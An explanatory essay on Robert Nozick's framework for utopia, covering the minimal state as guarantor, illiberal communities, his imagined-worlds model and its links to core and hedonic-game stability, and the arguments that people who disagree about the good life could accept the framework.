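# Nozick's framework for utopia and the minimum rules its guarantor must enforce

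## What is Nozick's framework for utopia?

The framework for utopia is an idea in political philosophy about how people who want different kinds of society can live alongside one another. Robert Nozick proposed it in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People would be free to form many communities, each living by its own rules, whereas most writers of utopias have described a single ideal society. The framework is the common order that stops these communities from conquering one another and keeps their members free to leave.

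Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher who spent most of his career at Harvard. He had been a socialist as a student. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he became a libertarian mainly through conversations with a fellow graduate student at Princeton. Libertarians hold that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, and that the state may do little beyond protecting those rights. The same friend introduced him to the economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who thought that even a very small state violates rights. Nozick accepted the rights but set out to show that such a state need not violate them. The resulting book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, won the National Book Award in 1975. It was also a reply to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which John Rawls had defended redistribution in favour of the worst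 off.

### The plan of the book

The preface states three conclusions: a minimal state is legitimate, any larger state violates people's rights, and the minimal state is "inspiring as well as right". Nozick's minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains that in practice this means a police force, an army and courts, with taxes to pay for them. The state may not tax some citizens to pay for other people's schooling or health care, or forbid people things for their own good.

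Part I of the book answers the anarchist. It starts from people who have rights but no government. They buy protection from private agencies, and in each territory one agency comes to dominate. That agency then forbids outsiders to punish its clients using unreliable methods of judging guilt, because these put the clients at risk. It now has a monopoly of force, though it still protects only those who pay (Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state). But the outsiders have lost the means of enforcing their own rights, so the agency owes them compensation, and the easiest way to compensate them is to protect them too. Once it protects everyone in the territory, it is a minimal state. Nobody planned this state and, if each step of the argument holds, nobody's rights were violated in forming it. An anarchist will object that the paying clients now subsidise everybody else, which looks a lot like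 redistribution. Nozick answers that they are compensating the outsiders for a loss that their own agency imposed.

Part II deals with people who want the state to do more, above all to even out incomes. For Nozick, a holding is just if its owner acquired it in the right way, whatever the overall distribution. In his best-known example, income starts out distributed in whatever way you think fair. A million fans then pay 25 cents each to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. It is hard to say where injustice came in, since the fans gave away only what was theirs. Yet the fair distribution is gone, and the state can restore it only by interfering repeatedly. Rawls later replied that the interference need not surprise anybody, because if the tax rules are public, people earn their money knowing that some of it will be taxed.

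Nozick raises the complaint that a state of policemen and judges is a dull thing to hope for, asking whether anyone would man barricades for it. Part III, a single chapter, is his reply. He presented it at a symposium on utopia in 1969, before he wrote the nine chapters that now come first, and he meant it to stand without them. In a footnote, he sets aside the moral arguments for liberty so that the case for the framework will not depend on them.

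This independence matters because Nozick's theory of rights is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a commonplace that the book gives the rights no foundation, and Nozick admits in the preface that he has no precise theory of their moral basis. The philosopher Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that rejecting Nozick's theory of rights therefore does not answer the argument about utopia.

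### The framework, its communities and its guarantor

Under the framework, people may join any community that will admit them, shape it as they and the other members like, and leave it. A community is any group that lives by its own rules within the common order. Nozick's examples include kibbutzim, yoga ashrams and the "villages of unity and cooperation" of the nineteenth-century reformer Robert Owen, and he expects "visionaries and crackpots" to try building communities too. Some communities will flourish and others will lose their members.

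Nozick calls his framework a meta-utopia, a setting in which people can try out many utopias rather than one utopia in which everybody has to live. Bader defines the word more strictly, drawing on Nozick's thought experiment about imagined worlds. On Bader's definition, a framework is a meta-utopia only when no member of any community in it would rather belong to a different community that the member believes would last. The two senses differ widely, since a society could allow every experiment and still be full of people stuck in failed ones. Nozick recognizes this, writing that nobody could believe utopia would exist ten minutes after the framework did. He praises what develops within the framework over a long time.

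Some communities will not want to respect the common order, so presumably someone has to enforce it. Nozick speaks of a "central authority". The more general term "guarantor" covers a state, a federation or anything else that can hold every community to the framework's rules. Nozick is not certain that one is needed (he writes of its role, "if any"), and he leaves its form open.

At the end of the chapter, though, Nozick calls the framework "equivalent to" the minimal state. If that is right, the guarantor's rules are the minimal state's rules against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we have to presume that he meant this, except where people give up some of those protections when they join a community, but it notes that he never quite says so.

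Bader doubts that the chapter establishes that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. He argues that it shows at most that a state with more duties than the minimal one cannot suit every possible utopia, because any further restriction on communities rules out one that somebody might want. It does not show that the minimal state is needed, since a state with fewer duties, or no state at all, might do as well. The guarantor is also supposed to stop one community from seizing another's assets, and to identify a seizure it needs an account of who owns what. The argument from utopia does not provide one, and Nozick's account of ownership is in Part II, which this chapter was meant to do without. Both objections seem sound insofar as they show that the equivalence is asserted rather than proven, so the guarantor's rules still have to be worked out.

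### Illiberal communities in a libertarian framework

Nozick's framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be, and he adds that perhaps none of them will choose to be. A community may control which books circulate among its members, limit their sexual conduct, interfere in their lives for their own good, or make them share what they earn. Libertarians would condemn each of these practices if a central state enforced it. Nozick allows them because the members have agreed to them, and in a free society people can contract into restrictions that a government has no right to impose. For example, a person can freely choose to enter a strict monastery and give up a great deal of freedom.

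A reader who knows the framework's rules knows very little about how people will live under them. Nozick says that capitalist institutions might not operate anywhere, although the framework permits them. He also thinks that nearly all utopian writing is about the communities within the framework. He doesn't criticize it for this, because people live in communities, and the framework would have nothing in it without somebody's vision of a good one.

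Nozick's argument is partly addressed to socialists, who seem to have little reason to object to the framework if they may build socialist communities wherever they can find willing members. Four years after the book, in a short essay for *Reason* magazine called "Who Would Choose Socialism?", he tried to estimate how many people would be willing to join. He thought the Israeli kibbutz, a collective settlement whose members share their property, was a decent test, since Israelis could choose between socialist life and an alternative that were both fairly attractive. About six per cent of the adult population had chosen the kibbutz. Nozick suspected that socialists are tempted to impose their ideal on everyone because they sense that few people would volunteer. The figure is weak evidence, because it comes from one country in one decade and a person might turn down a kibbutz for reasons that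 have little to do with equality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick, oddly, seems to expect people to seek out others like themselves, so that nearly all the variety lies between communities and hardly any within them. But real communities contain people who disagree with the rules and still want to stay.

### Why a kibbutz may do what a nation may not

Nozick sees that these people are a problem for him. Earlier in the book he argues that a person has a right to opt out of a nation's compulsory schemes, including redistribution. Yet he thinks a kibbutz may properly refuse to let a member stay while opting out of equal sharing, so he has to explain why a nation may not do the same.

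Nozick argues that the cost of making exceptions can't be the whole explanation. Even if a small community could exempt one member at little cost, and the member offered to pay, the others could still refuse, because a commune with exemptions may no longer be the kind of group they wanted. He also denies that the difference is just that there are many communities to choose from and only a few nations. Suppose almost everyone wants to live communally, so that no other kind of community can survive. Then the one person who dislikes sharing has to conform. Nozick maintains that this doesn't violate the person's rights, since he never had a right to other people's help in living differently. This position is consistent, but it offers little comfort to someone who is free to leave but has no other kind of community to join.

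Nozick writes that the difference between a nation and a small community seems to him to lie in whether people live face to face. In a nation, I may be miserable knowing that people somewhere don't conform, but they haven't harmed me. In a small community, I meet them every day, and their conduct changes the surroundings in which I live. He adds a second distinction, which he thinks generally runs parallel to the first. The members of a small community can jointly own its land, which entitles them to decide as a body what happens there, whereas the citizens of a nation don't jointly own its territory and so have no such entitlement.

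The appeal to face-to-face life is the weaker of these two grounds. Closeness comes in degrees, and it is not obvious why offence should justify compulsion when people share a dining hall but count for nothing when they live a hundred miles apart. Ownership is a firmer ground for Nozick, given how much of the book rests on it, but it permits more than he might like. He imagines all the separate landowners of a country agreeing that nobody may live on their land without giving a set share of income to the poor. This would have the same effect as a national law, and he does not object to it in principle. He says instead that the agreement would break down, because some owners could always gain by defecting. So in this case the dissenter's protection against a country-wide rule is the difficulty of keeping all the owners in the agreement.

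The two distinctions also don't coincide in a village where everyone knows everyone but the houses belong to separate owners and the streets are public. May a majority of the voters ban nudity in the street? If so, may they also ban hand-holding by mixed-race couples because they find it offensive? Private owners can set rules for their own premises, but nobody owns the street in that way, and people can't easily avoid what they see there. Nozick then imagines a majority that says it can't bear the sight of anyone who hasn't given a certain share of income to the needy, and requires everybody to wear a badge in public as proof of having paid. This dress rule would bring back the redistribution that he forbids the nation to impose.

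Nozick asks where the majority could have got such a right, and whether the answer is to have no public places at all. That would bring its own dangers. He thinks his proviso on property would avert some of them, because it gives people a claim to compensation when other people's acquisitions leave them worse off overall. He says he does not see how to resolve these issues and raises them "only to leave them".

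The gap is larger than Nozick's brief treatment suggests. A kibbutz has founders, jointly held land and members who agreed to its terms. Most towns have none of these, but their inhabitants still share streets. Somebody has to decide who makes the rules for a shared space, and the people who share it cannot settle this by consent when they disagree about who should make them.

The same difficulty arises for the framework as a whole. Which rules must hold in every community if communities may settle everything else for themselves? Writers on advanced AI have returned to this question because they can imagine a guarantor far stronger than a federation of communities. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, might be able to enforce the same rules on every community. A mistake in those rules could be very hard to correct, and nobody could escape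 it by moving to another community.

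## What does Nozick's model of imagined worlds show?

Nozick starts his chapter on utopia by asking what the best of all possible worlds would be like. That depends on who it would be best for, since the world I would most like to live in is probably not the one you would choose. A utopia ought to be the best world for each person in it. To find out whether such a world is possible, Nozick imagines that anyone dissatisfied with a world can make a new one and move there.

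Nozick is comparing institutions rather than lucky outcomes. A society designed on the assumption that everything will go well might, if everything did, achieve more than a more cautious society can. In a footnote he calls this design principle imprudent, because the risk of failure would make such a society too dangerous to choose.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick asks you to imagine a world to live in. It can leave out people who are now alive and include beings who have never existed. Like you, everyone in it can imagine a world of their own and move there, or they can stay. The inhabitants of those worlds can do the same. If some of your companions leave, your world goes on without them, and you can then abandon it and imagine another. Nozick gives the power to imagine worlds to every "rational" creature, by which he means any being with the properties that give human beings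 their full rights. He doesn't say what those properties are.

The process might go on forever, but there might also be stable worlds, in which everyone chooses to stay. Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave it for any other world they can imagine, provided that the inhabitants of that other world have the same right to leave. An *east-berlin* is a world in which some rational inhabitants may not move to some of the associations they can imagine. (East Germany had put up the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop its citizens from leaving.) Barring even one rational inhabitant from one such association is enough to make a world an east-berlin.

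No member of a stable association can imagine another association that he would rather belong to and that he believes would be stable. The requirement that he believe it would be stable is needed because people can easily imagine better worlds that wouldn't last. For example, I might like to live among a thousand brilliant people who did all my housework, but they would soon leave.

Bader takes stability to be exactly what makes a world utopian in Nozick's model. The inhabitants judge their world by their own standards, so we can say whether it is the best world for them without a theory of the good life. People who disagree about which world is best therefore can't share a utopia, although each might have one. Bader adds that the comparison covers only institutions, so a world could be utopian in this sense and still be miserable for other reasons. It could also change as people's preferences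 change and different institutions become best, whereas traditional utopias are usually static.

### Breakaway groups and the core

If you imagined a world in which you were an absolute monarch living off everyone else's work, your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they would leave and create it. The same reasoning applies to a group of any size that the rest would be better off without. Nozick's general condition is that a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of only themselves, because such a group would secede.

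Nozick points out that this is close to the core, an idea in game theory. If a set of people N can produce something together, v(S) is what any group S within N could produce on its own. A division of v(N) is in the core if every group S receives at least v(S) in total. If some group received less, its members could leave, produce v(S) by themselves and share it so that each gained.

The fit isn't perfect. Nozick notes that members of a possible breakaway group might stay because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. People might also stay because many overlapping groups could leave and nobody could work out which one to join. He also warns that his model is in some ways more complicated than the economies for which economists had proved theorems about the core, so he can't simply carry their results over.

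The condition gives less protection against exploitation than the example of the monarch suggests. Suppose Ann owns the only well, and the others can produce nothing without her. A division that gives Ann everything is in the core, since the others would have nothing if they left. In Nozick's model they could escape by imagining a world with a second well, but people with no second well to go to would have to accept Ann's terms or starve.

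### Does each member receive what he contributes?

Nozick next tries to work out how much each member of a stable association receives. Suppose I have imagined an association, and the other members are deciding whether to leave and form one without me. They face the same decision as they would if they already had their own association and I applied to join. Either way, they compare life with me to life without me. They won't have me if they give up more to me than they gain from my presence, so I can take at most what they gain.

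Nozick concludes that I need not accept less than that limit, because associations will bid for me until I receive my whole marginal contribution, meaning the difference that my presence makes to the others. If one association offers me less than it would gain from my joining, another that values me equally can gain by offering slightly more, and a third can outbid the second. They can't conspire to hold down what I receive, because I can always imagine another bidder. Nozick compares this to firms competing for a worker. He says that he offers an intuitive argument for this and no formal one.

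The upper limit is correct, and it is easy to prove for the core. The other members must together receive at least v(N without i), or they would leave. Member i can therefore receive at most v(N) − v(N without i), which is his marginal contribution. But it doesn't follow that all the members can receive this much at once.

Suppose each of three people produces 2 alone, any two produce 6 together, and all three produce 12. If the three share equally, they get 4 each. Someone who left alone would have only 2, and a pair who left would have 6 between them instead of 8, so the division 4-4-4 is in the core. Each person's marginal contribution is 12 − 6 = 6. Giving everyone that much would take 18, but there is only 12 to divide. The total is too high because the last 6 units depend on all three people being there, and the calculation counts all 6 as each person's contribution.

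A defender of Nozick might reply that this example leaves out competition, since there are no other associations to bid for members. If we add three more people of the same kind, and groups larger than three produce no more than they would by splitting up, the six can form two groups of three and produce 24 in all. Competition now rules out the unequal division 6-4-2, which was also in the core when there were only three people. Every possible group of three must receive at least 12, and so must the other three people. Since the total is 24, each group of three must receive exactly 12, which is possible only if everybody gets 4.

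But the marginal contribution is still 6, because five people would produce 12 + 6 = 18. A pair would gain 6 by admitting a third person, but the bidding doesn't reach 6 because giving him all of it would leave them with 3 each, and each of them can get 4 elsewhere. Nozick supposes "for the moment" that the bidding association has a single utility function, as if it were one buyer. This leaves out the offers that its members are also receiving.

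The result does hold when the marginal contributions add up to exactly the total, for example when each new member adds 4 whatever the size of the group. Nobody can then receive less than he adds unless somebody else receives more than he adds, which the core rules out. Economists usually secure this condition by assuming constant returns to scale, so that twice as many people with twice as many resources produce twice as much. This assumption is awkward for a theory of communities, since people often join a community to do things together that they can't do separately. In general, the bidding argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody can take more than he adds.

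Nozick himself allows an exception when the imaginer supposes that everyone in a world accepts some other principle of distribution, such as equal shares. They will then divide things by that principle. The agreement has to be unanimous, since anyone who prefers a different principle will move to a world of people who share his view. Members who receive their marginal contributions may also give some of them away. So even if the bidding argument worked, it would not show that stable associations look like markets. These associations need not all be pleasant either, since Nozick admits that the shared principle "might be quite atrocious".

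### Whether any association is stable

There may also be no stable associations. If people leave whenever another group would value them more, everyone can settle down only if each person's companions value him more than any other possible group would. Nozick doubts that such groups exist for everybody, so he weakens the requirement by comparing a person's companions only with other *stable* groups.

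Stability can fail with only three people. Suppose one person alone produces 0, any two produce 6, and all three produce 8. No arrangement of these three people is stable. If all three stay together, some pair receives at most two-thirds of 8, or about 5.3, and would do better by leaving to produce 6. If Ann and Ben leave and split the 6 equally, Cal gets nothing. Cal can then offer Ben 4 of the 6 they would produce together and keep 2, which makes both better off. Ann is now alone and can make Cal a better offer. If Ann and Ben split the 6 unequally instead, whoever received less would be easier to tempt away.

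The marginal contributions also show that no division of the 8 is in the core. Each person's marginal contribution is 8 − 6 = 2, and a division in the core cannot give anyone more than that. Everyone together could then receive at most 6, which is less than the 8 available.

Adding a fourth person makes a stable arrangement possible. Suppose groups of one, two and three produce what they did before, and all four people together produce 12. They can now form two pairs, each splitting its product 3-3, and no one can gain by regrouping. A person who changed partners would still have only 6 to share, a group of three would have 8 where its members now have 9, and all four together would have the same 12 as now. In Nozick's model, Cal could have imagined a partner as soon as Ann and Ben left him. Actual people can't create a partner by imagining one, so the three might go on changing partners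 indefinitely. That need not be a disaster, but none of them would be living in a utopia as the model defines it.

Nozick gives a different case in which the supply of new people is the problem. If a community of n members has a total income of n² and shares it equally, ten people share 100 and get 10 each, while eleven share 121 and get 11 each. Everyone does better in a larger community, so people keep leaving for larger ones without end. In a fixed population, this would stop once everybody was in one community, because a breakaway group of k people would get only k each. That result would be stable, but Nozick wanted his argument to explain why there should be many communities.

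Bader accepts that stable worlds can exist only if there is a limit to how good worlds can get. He finds such a limit plausible if we compare only institutions and hold everything else fixed, which would exclude gains that come simply from having more people. If there is no limit, he thinks the argument could be restated in terms of improvements, so that the framework would help people reach better communities even if there was no best one. This seems a sensible fallback, although it gives up the promise of a world that none of its members can improve on.

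Another problem is that the definition of stability is circular. Whether a group is stable depends on which rival groups are stable, and that depends on their own rivals. Nozick says that this "won't do", but he has no replacement that would let him prove anything interesting. Bader thinks the circularity is harmless. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a better one, or if every better one is unstable because of some further world that is both better and stable, and so on. He concedes that we can't always state these conditions in a finite number of steps.

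The n² communities show that this can matter. Suppose people judge correctly which communities are stable. If a community of ten were stable, every larger one would have to be unstable, because otherwise the ten would prefer to join it. But a community of eleven is unstable only if some still larger community is stable, which we have just ruled out. So the community of ten can't be stable, and by the same reasoning no community of any size can be. But then the ten have no stable larger community to leave for, so their community is stable after all, and the definition contradicts itself in this case.

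We could avoid this by calling a world stable only if nobody in it can imagine a better one, lasting or not. But then my thousand brilliant housekeepers count against every world I might live in, and very few worlds would be stable. If we go by what people *believe* would last, as Nozick's first statement does, there is no contradiction. But a bad community may survive because its members wrongly think anything better wouldn't last.

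Later economists studied hedonic games, which resemble Nozick's problem more closely than a market does. *The core-partition of hedonic games* (Iehlé 2005) defines these as games in which each player cares only about who else is in his group. This suits Nozick's model, in which one association affects another only by drawing away its members. Here too there may be no stable arrangement. Suppose Ann would most like to live with Ben, Ben with Cal, and Cal with Ann, and that each of them would rather live with either of the others than alone or as a threesome. Whichever two move in together, one of them would rather live with the third, who would also prefer that to living alone. Hedonic games don't include payments, so better pay can't settle the matter.

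Stable arrangements do exist if we restrict people's preferences. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, considered people who each assign a number to every other person and value a group by the sum of its members' numbers. If the feelings are mutual, so that Ann's number for Ben is the same as his for her, there is always some arrangement in which nobody wants to move to another group on his own. This is because the total of the numbers for all pairs who live in the same group rises whenever someone moves to a group he likes better. A finite population can be divided into groups in only finitely many ways, so the total must eventually stop rising, and then nobody wants to move.

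Mutual feelings make a circle like that of Ann, Ben and Cal impossible, but few people can count on them. The theorem also covers only people who move one at a time, whereas Nozick requires that no *group* would gain by leaving together. Iehlé found a necessary and sufficient condition on preferences for that stronger kind of stability. Telling whether a stable arrangement exists in a particular case may still be very hard. According to *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012), Ballester proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that would settle every large case in a reasonable time. The later theory therefore shows that stable associations exist under some conditions, but Nozick's model does little to ensure that those conditions hold.

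Nozick himself is hopeful for a different reason. A person may gain a great deal from living among other people and having a normal social life, while the others give up almost nothing. Nozick's earlier measure of what a person takes from an association, which is what the others give up to him, barely counts this benefit. People want to maximize everything they get, so they may turn down the group that would give up the most to them. Nozick therefore says, "No one will choose to be a queen bee", surrounded by inferior beings who depend on him. He expects a stable association to contain people with many different talents who enjoy one another's excellence.

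This attractive picture depends on what people happen to want. Some people would rather be the best chess player in a village than the tenth best in a city. This further weakens the bidding argument, because the highest bidder may not win if people care about things other than the bid.

### People made to want what you want

The model assumes that people will leave a world that treats them badly, but you imagine the inhabitants of your world and could imagine them wanting to stay. Nozick considers a world of abject slaves whose strongest wish is to live in that particular world. They are free to leave but never will, because they believe no other association could offer them a better world. By the definitions given so far, this world is a stable association and you are its monarch.

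Nozick says that freedom to leave is not enough in this model to give everyone the right sort of equality, since you have imagined the other inhabitants and they haven't imagined you. He therefore bans certain descriptions of imagined people, rather than trying to describe what they should be like, which he thinks would be messy. Your description of a world may not logically imply that any inhabitant most wants to live in it, or most wants to live with a certain person or kind of person and will do whatever that person says. The ban also covers what the inhabitant wants second most and so on, so you can't get round it by giving an obedient inhabitant one stronger wish.

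An imaginer could still get round this restriction by describing a childhood that he expects to produce adults who want to serve him, without mentioning their wants. Nothing about their wants follows *logically* from this description. Nozick gives operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour by reward and punishment, as an example of a theory that might be used in this way. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who developed it, also wrote *Walden Two*, a novel that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) gives as an example of a utopia in which social engineering instils conformity in the citizens.

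Nozick therefore adds that you may not describe people and their world so that you *know* that such wants will follow causally. He thinks it would be too strict to exclude every description that happens to produce them, because "If he doesn't know about it, he can't exploit it." Similarly, since there is no mechanical test for what follows logically from a description, he excludes a world as soon as anyone knows that a forbidden want follows. If someone thinks of another trick, we can add another proviso, and Nozick accepts this procedure as long as the number of possible tricks is finite.

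He gives no reason to think that it is, and other tricks are easy to find. I could describe an upbringing that makes people servile nine times out of ten, so that I never know the outcome in any particular case. Or I could imagine that everyone accepts a general principle that happens to favour me, which Nozick explicitly permits. For example, the principle that founders deserve a double share doesn't mention me by name, but it favours me because I founded the world.

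Bader suggests replacing the whole series of provisos with a simpler rule that populations are generated at random, so that nobody can choose the inhabitants' preferences. But if I may abandon a world whenever I like and draw another population, I can keep drawing until I get a servile one. We would then have to limit how often I may draw, or accept that people who are servile by chance are as well off in my world as anyone else is in theirs.

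Which of these we prefer depends on what the ban is for. Bader thinks it is meant to stop the model from becoming trivial, since otherwise we could make any world stable by stipulating that its inhabitants like it. On that view, nothing is wrong with servility that arises by chance. But if the ban is meant to stop anyone from ruling over people whose wishes keep them in submission, it doesn't matter how they came to have those wishes. The inhabitants' standards can't decide between these views, because the slaves approve of their world. Nozick's talk of equality points towards the second view, but his exemption for wants that the imaginer doesn't know about fits the first better.

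A missing proviso does little harm in a thought experiment, because we can add it and start again. It would be much more serious in rules for creating actual minds, because the people writing the rules might discover the omission only after the minds existed.

The problem already arises with children. Nozick remarks that utopian writers greatly emphasize moulding the young, and he answers in a footnote that "People are not to be transformed." He wants a short and pleasant history to lead from people like us to the inhabitants of utopia, who would be our grandchildren and recognizably part of the same family. But all parents shape what their children want, and some communities raise children in the hope that they will never want to leave. A strict ban on transforming people would forbid much ordinary upbringing in actual communities, but without the ban a community could let everyone leave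 and still make sure that hardly anybody did.

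## Why would people who disagree about the good life accept the framework?

Nobody can move to a new world by imagining one, so the model alone can't justify the framework. Real communities interfere with one another, moving between them takes time and money, and too few people may want to live in the one you have in mind. Nozick also concedes that coming close to the model need not be good. If we can meet only some of its conditions, the arrangement closest to it may be worse than a very different one. He therefore gives three further arguments for the framework, which he calls routes: people differ, they can't have every good thing at once, and they are too complicated for anyone to design their society from scratch.

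### People differ and goods conflict

Nozick lists some three dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, the anarchist Emma Goldman and the baseball manager Casey Stengel, and ends with "you, and your parents". He asks which society would be best for all of them, including whether it would be urban or agricultural and whether it would have marriage, religion or private property. He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everybody, and even more incredible that we could already know them. He adds that no utopian writer has all his citizens spend their days in exactly the same way, and he thinks the reasons for allowing this variety also count against having only one kind of community.

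Even if different lives are best for different people, it doesn't immediately follow that they need different kinds of community, since people who lead very different lives can share a city. Nozick separates the two claims, and he needs the second, that no single kind of community would suit all those lives. It seems true, because some ways of life depend on what the neighbours do. Someone who wants to live where everybody keeps the Sabbath, or where nobody is richer than anybody else, can't do so in a city whose inhabitants live as they please.

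Someone who firmly believes in objective values could accept the argument, because it doesn't assume that values are subjective. Nozick allows that each person may have an objectively best life, provided that these lives differ enough to need different communities. He also allows that many very different lives may tie as best for the same person. Either view leads to many communities.

The second route needs even less disagreement, because people can share values and still weigh them differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both value solitude and company, but Ann would give up far more company to be left alone. The village that suits her best is too quiet for him. A range of communities with slightly different mixes of the two lets each of them choose the closest fit. Nozick expects opponents to call this the smorgasbord conception of utopia, and he replies that they must prefer a town with one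 restaurant and one item on the menu. He admits that the range will be limited, so many people will find no community that fits them exactly, but more of them can come close than if there were only one.

### Design devices and filter devices

Nozick addresses the third route to people unconvinced by the first two. He supposes, "falsely" by his own account, that one kind of society is best for everyone. Even then, he argues, we would have to find out what that society is like.

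Nozick uses the term "design device" for the method of working out the best society and then building everything on that plan. He asks us to picture cavemen meeting to settle the best possible society for all time, and then asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The alternative is a filter device, which starts with many candidates and eliminates most of them. The result depends on how the candidates arise and on what the filter rejects. Filters suit people who know little, because they can often recognize a failure without being able to describe a success.

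In the framework, people filter communities by trying them out and then leaving or changing the ones they don't like. Visionaries may still design whatever communities they want and look for members. Nozick expects both the filtering and the designs to improve. People who have lived somewhere better will turn down communities they would once have accepted, and founders can build on what has worked. People can also return to an abandoned idea if conditions change, whereas a mutation lost in biological evolution is hard to recover.

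Nozick applies the same distinction to genetic engineering. He says biologists tend to treat it as a design problem, asking which types of person would be best to produce. He suggests instead a "genetic supermarket", where prospective parents would choose for themselves within certain moral limits. For him, its great virtue is that no central authority would decide what future human beings should be like.

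Nozick wants people's decisions, rather than a fixed test, to filter communities because we can't write down in advance all the exceptions to our principles, although we often recognize one when we meet it. He grants that this doesn't show that each person should judge for himself, since judges working under general rules also decide particular cases. He concedes in a footnote that the framework isn't the only possible filter for finding a good society. A ministry that founded experimental towns and closed the unsuccessful ones would be a filter too.

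Bader thinks that commentators have made too much of this third route. Nozick's main case doesn't rest on it. He uses it only to show that people who believe in a single best society should want the framework too. Bader also doubts that it favours a minimal state. People may be too cautious to experiment much, and they might then learn more under a state that subsidized new communities than under one that left everybody alone. Nozick's own position is that people are free to stagnate if they wish. That is consistent with valuing liberty, but it is an odd defence of a method of discovery.

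### Would a better planner need the framework?

Nozick wants every idea tried out in practice, "not merely simulated on a computer". His main reasons are that we can't tell beforehand who will have the best ideas, and that we can describe some social patterns only after they have grown out of many people's actions. He adds in a footnote that writers who think they have worked everything out often discover, when they begin to write, that they must say something different. The gap between a plan for a society and life in that society must be far greater.

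These are all reasons to distrust human foresight, and they lose force as foresight improves. If a planner could predict much better than any human how a proposed community would turn out and how each person would take to living there, five hundred people would no longer have to spend ten years in a commune to discover that it doesn't work. The third route could therefore become much weaker as an argument about discovery.

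Even if a planner could predict how each person's life would go in any community, there would still be some reason to accept the framework. People's standards change with the lives they lead. Ann might be glad of her choice after ten years in a convent, and equally glad after ten years in a city. The planner could foresee both outcomes and still not know which to recommend, because each life would give Ann the standards by which she approved of it. Nozick also says, without arguing for it, that the framework is the best way to persuade large numbers of people that a society is the best one and to make that society last. A planner with a long record of correct predictions might persuade them too, but nobody could check that record unless people had tried at least some of the communities.

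The planner could also work inside the framework. She could publish her predictions, found the communities she thought best and invite people to join. If they believed her, the framework would hardly hinder her. She would have a reason to use force only if people were likely to reject good advice, or if her aims required some of them to live where they didn't want to.

Bader describes a case of the second kind, in which a village can't survive without its only doctor. She would rather live elsewhere, but everyone else considers the village ideal. Making her stay would leave one person dissatisfied, while letting her go would deprive all the others of their favourite community. If the aim is to get as many people as possible into their favourite communities, the planner should make her stay. Better predictions would only help the planner find more cases like this. Nozick's theory of rights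 forbids such trades, but he has put that theory aside for this chapter, and an argument about the best means to an end can't easily rule them out in its place.

The first two routes, which start from the facts that people differ and that goods conflict, don't depend on ignorance. A planner who knew everything about Moses and Elizabeth Taylor would presumably find more differences between them, and she still couldn't give Ben company and solitude at the same moment. The planner would therefore still want many communities, but she might assign people to them. It takes a further argument to show that people should choose for themselves.

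The second route comes closer to supplying one. If the right balance of solitude and company for Ann is simply the balance she prefers, the planner has to follow her preference, however much else the planner knows. If many lives tie as best for Ann, the planner has no ground for overruling her choice among them. But if exactly one life is objectively best for Ann and the planner knows which, neither route explains why Ann should be free to choose a worse one, because they base that freedom either on our ignorance or on treating people's own judgement as the standard.

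### Imperialists, missionaries and existentialists

Nozick also argues that the framework is common ground for nearly all utopians, including those who think everyone should live in the same way. Every utopian believes that good people as rational as himself would choose his kind of society. So every utopian should agree that the framework would suit a society of good people. Most also expect people to become good one day, perhaps after a few generations of proper upbringing. They should accept the framework "sooner or later", since each expects his own vision to win under it.

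This agreement is weaker than it sounds, since even two armies at war may agree that there should be peace once one of them has won. The important question is whether people would accept the framework now, while they still disagree, and Nozick's answer depends on what kind of utopian they are.

*Existential* utopians want their favoured kind of community to exist so that those who wish to live in it can. They don't mind if other people live differently, and Nozick thinks they can support the framework wholeheartedly. *Missionary* utopians hope to convert everybody but won't use force, because they think it crucial that people join willingly. They will support the framework too, though without much enthusiasm for the variety it permits. *Imperialistic* utopians are prepared to force everyone into one pattern, and will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them.

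Nozick describes how someone could be an imperialist without loving power. If he thinks that his pattern is best even for corrupt people, that they will never choose it, and that nothing can improve them, he will conclude that somebody must impose it for ever. Nozick replies that those who want to force the corrupt to be good are so obviously fallible themselves that few people would trust them with the power. He also agrees with Tocqueville that people acquire the virtues of free men only by being free. These are reasons for the rest of us to resist the imperialist, but they give him little reason to change his mind, since he doesn't think he is corrupt.

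The framework's potential support depends on how many people are imperialists. The libertarian writer Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, speculates that most people who care about politics are, even in the United States. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and his notion of imperialism is broad, since someone can want a national law without wanting everybody to live in one kind of community. Still, Nozick offers no estimate, and the common ground would be much smaller if Borders were even half right.

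### Does the framework impose an ideal of its own?

Several critics have argued that the framework is just one more ideal. Fowler argues in *Stability and Utopia* that communities which reject the minimal state will see it as forcing its ideals on them. The philosopher Eric Mack, although sympathetic to libertarianism, raised a related difficulty when he reviewed Nozick's book for *Reason*. Nozick's argument counts people as utopians only if their ideal doesn't involve coercing others. Mack says this borrows a commitment to voluntary action from the theory of natural rights, which the argument was supposed to do without. Simon Hailwood has also accused Nozick of needing moral assumptions to deal with imperialists.

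Bader replies by distinguishing imperialist communities from imperialist behaviour. If a sect believes that the whole world should live by its rules, the framework lets it found a town, run the town by those rules and go on hoping for world conquest. The framework forbids only the conquest itself. Every member may therefore live in the community he likes best, which is what Bader means by utopia. The members' unfulfilled wish is about how *other* people live.

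He makes this into a general limit on what the framework can achieve. It can in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not everyone's preferences about other people's communities or about what the common order should be. Bader concedes Fowler's point to this extent, since any common order is an imposition on those who would have preferred another, and nobody can leave this one for a rival. Having no common order wouldn't help, because it would satisfy only the anarchists.

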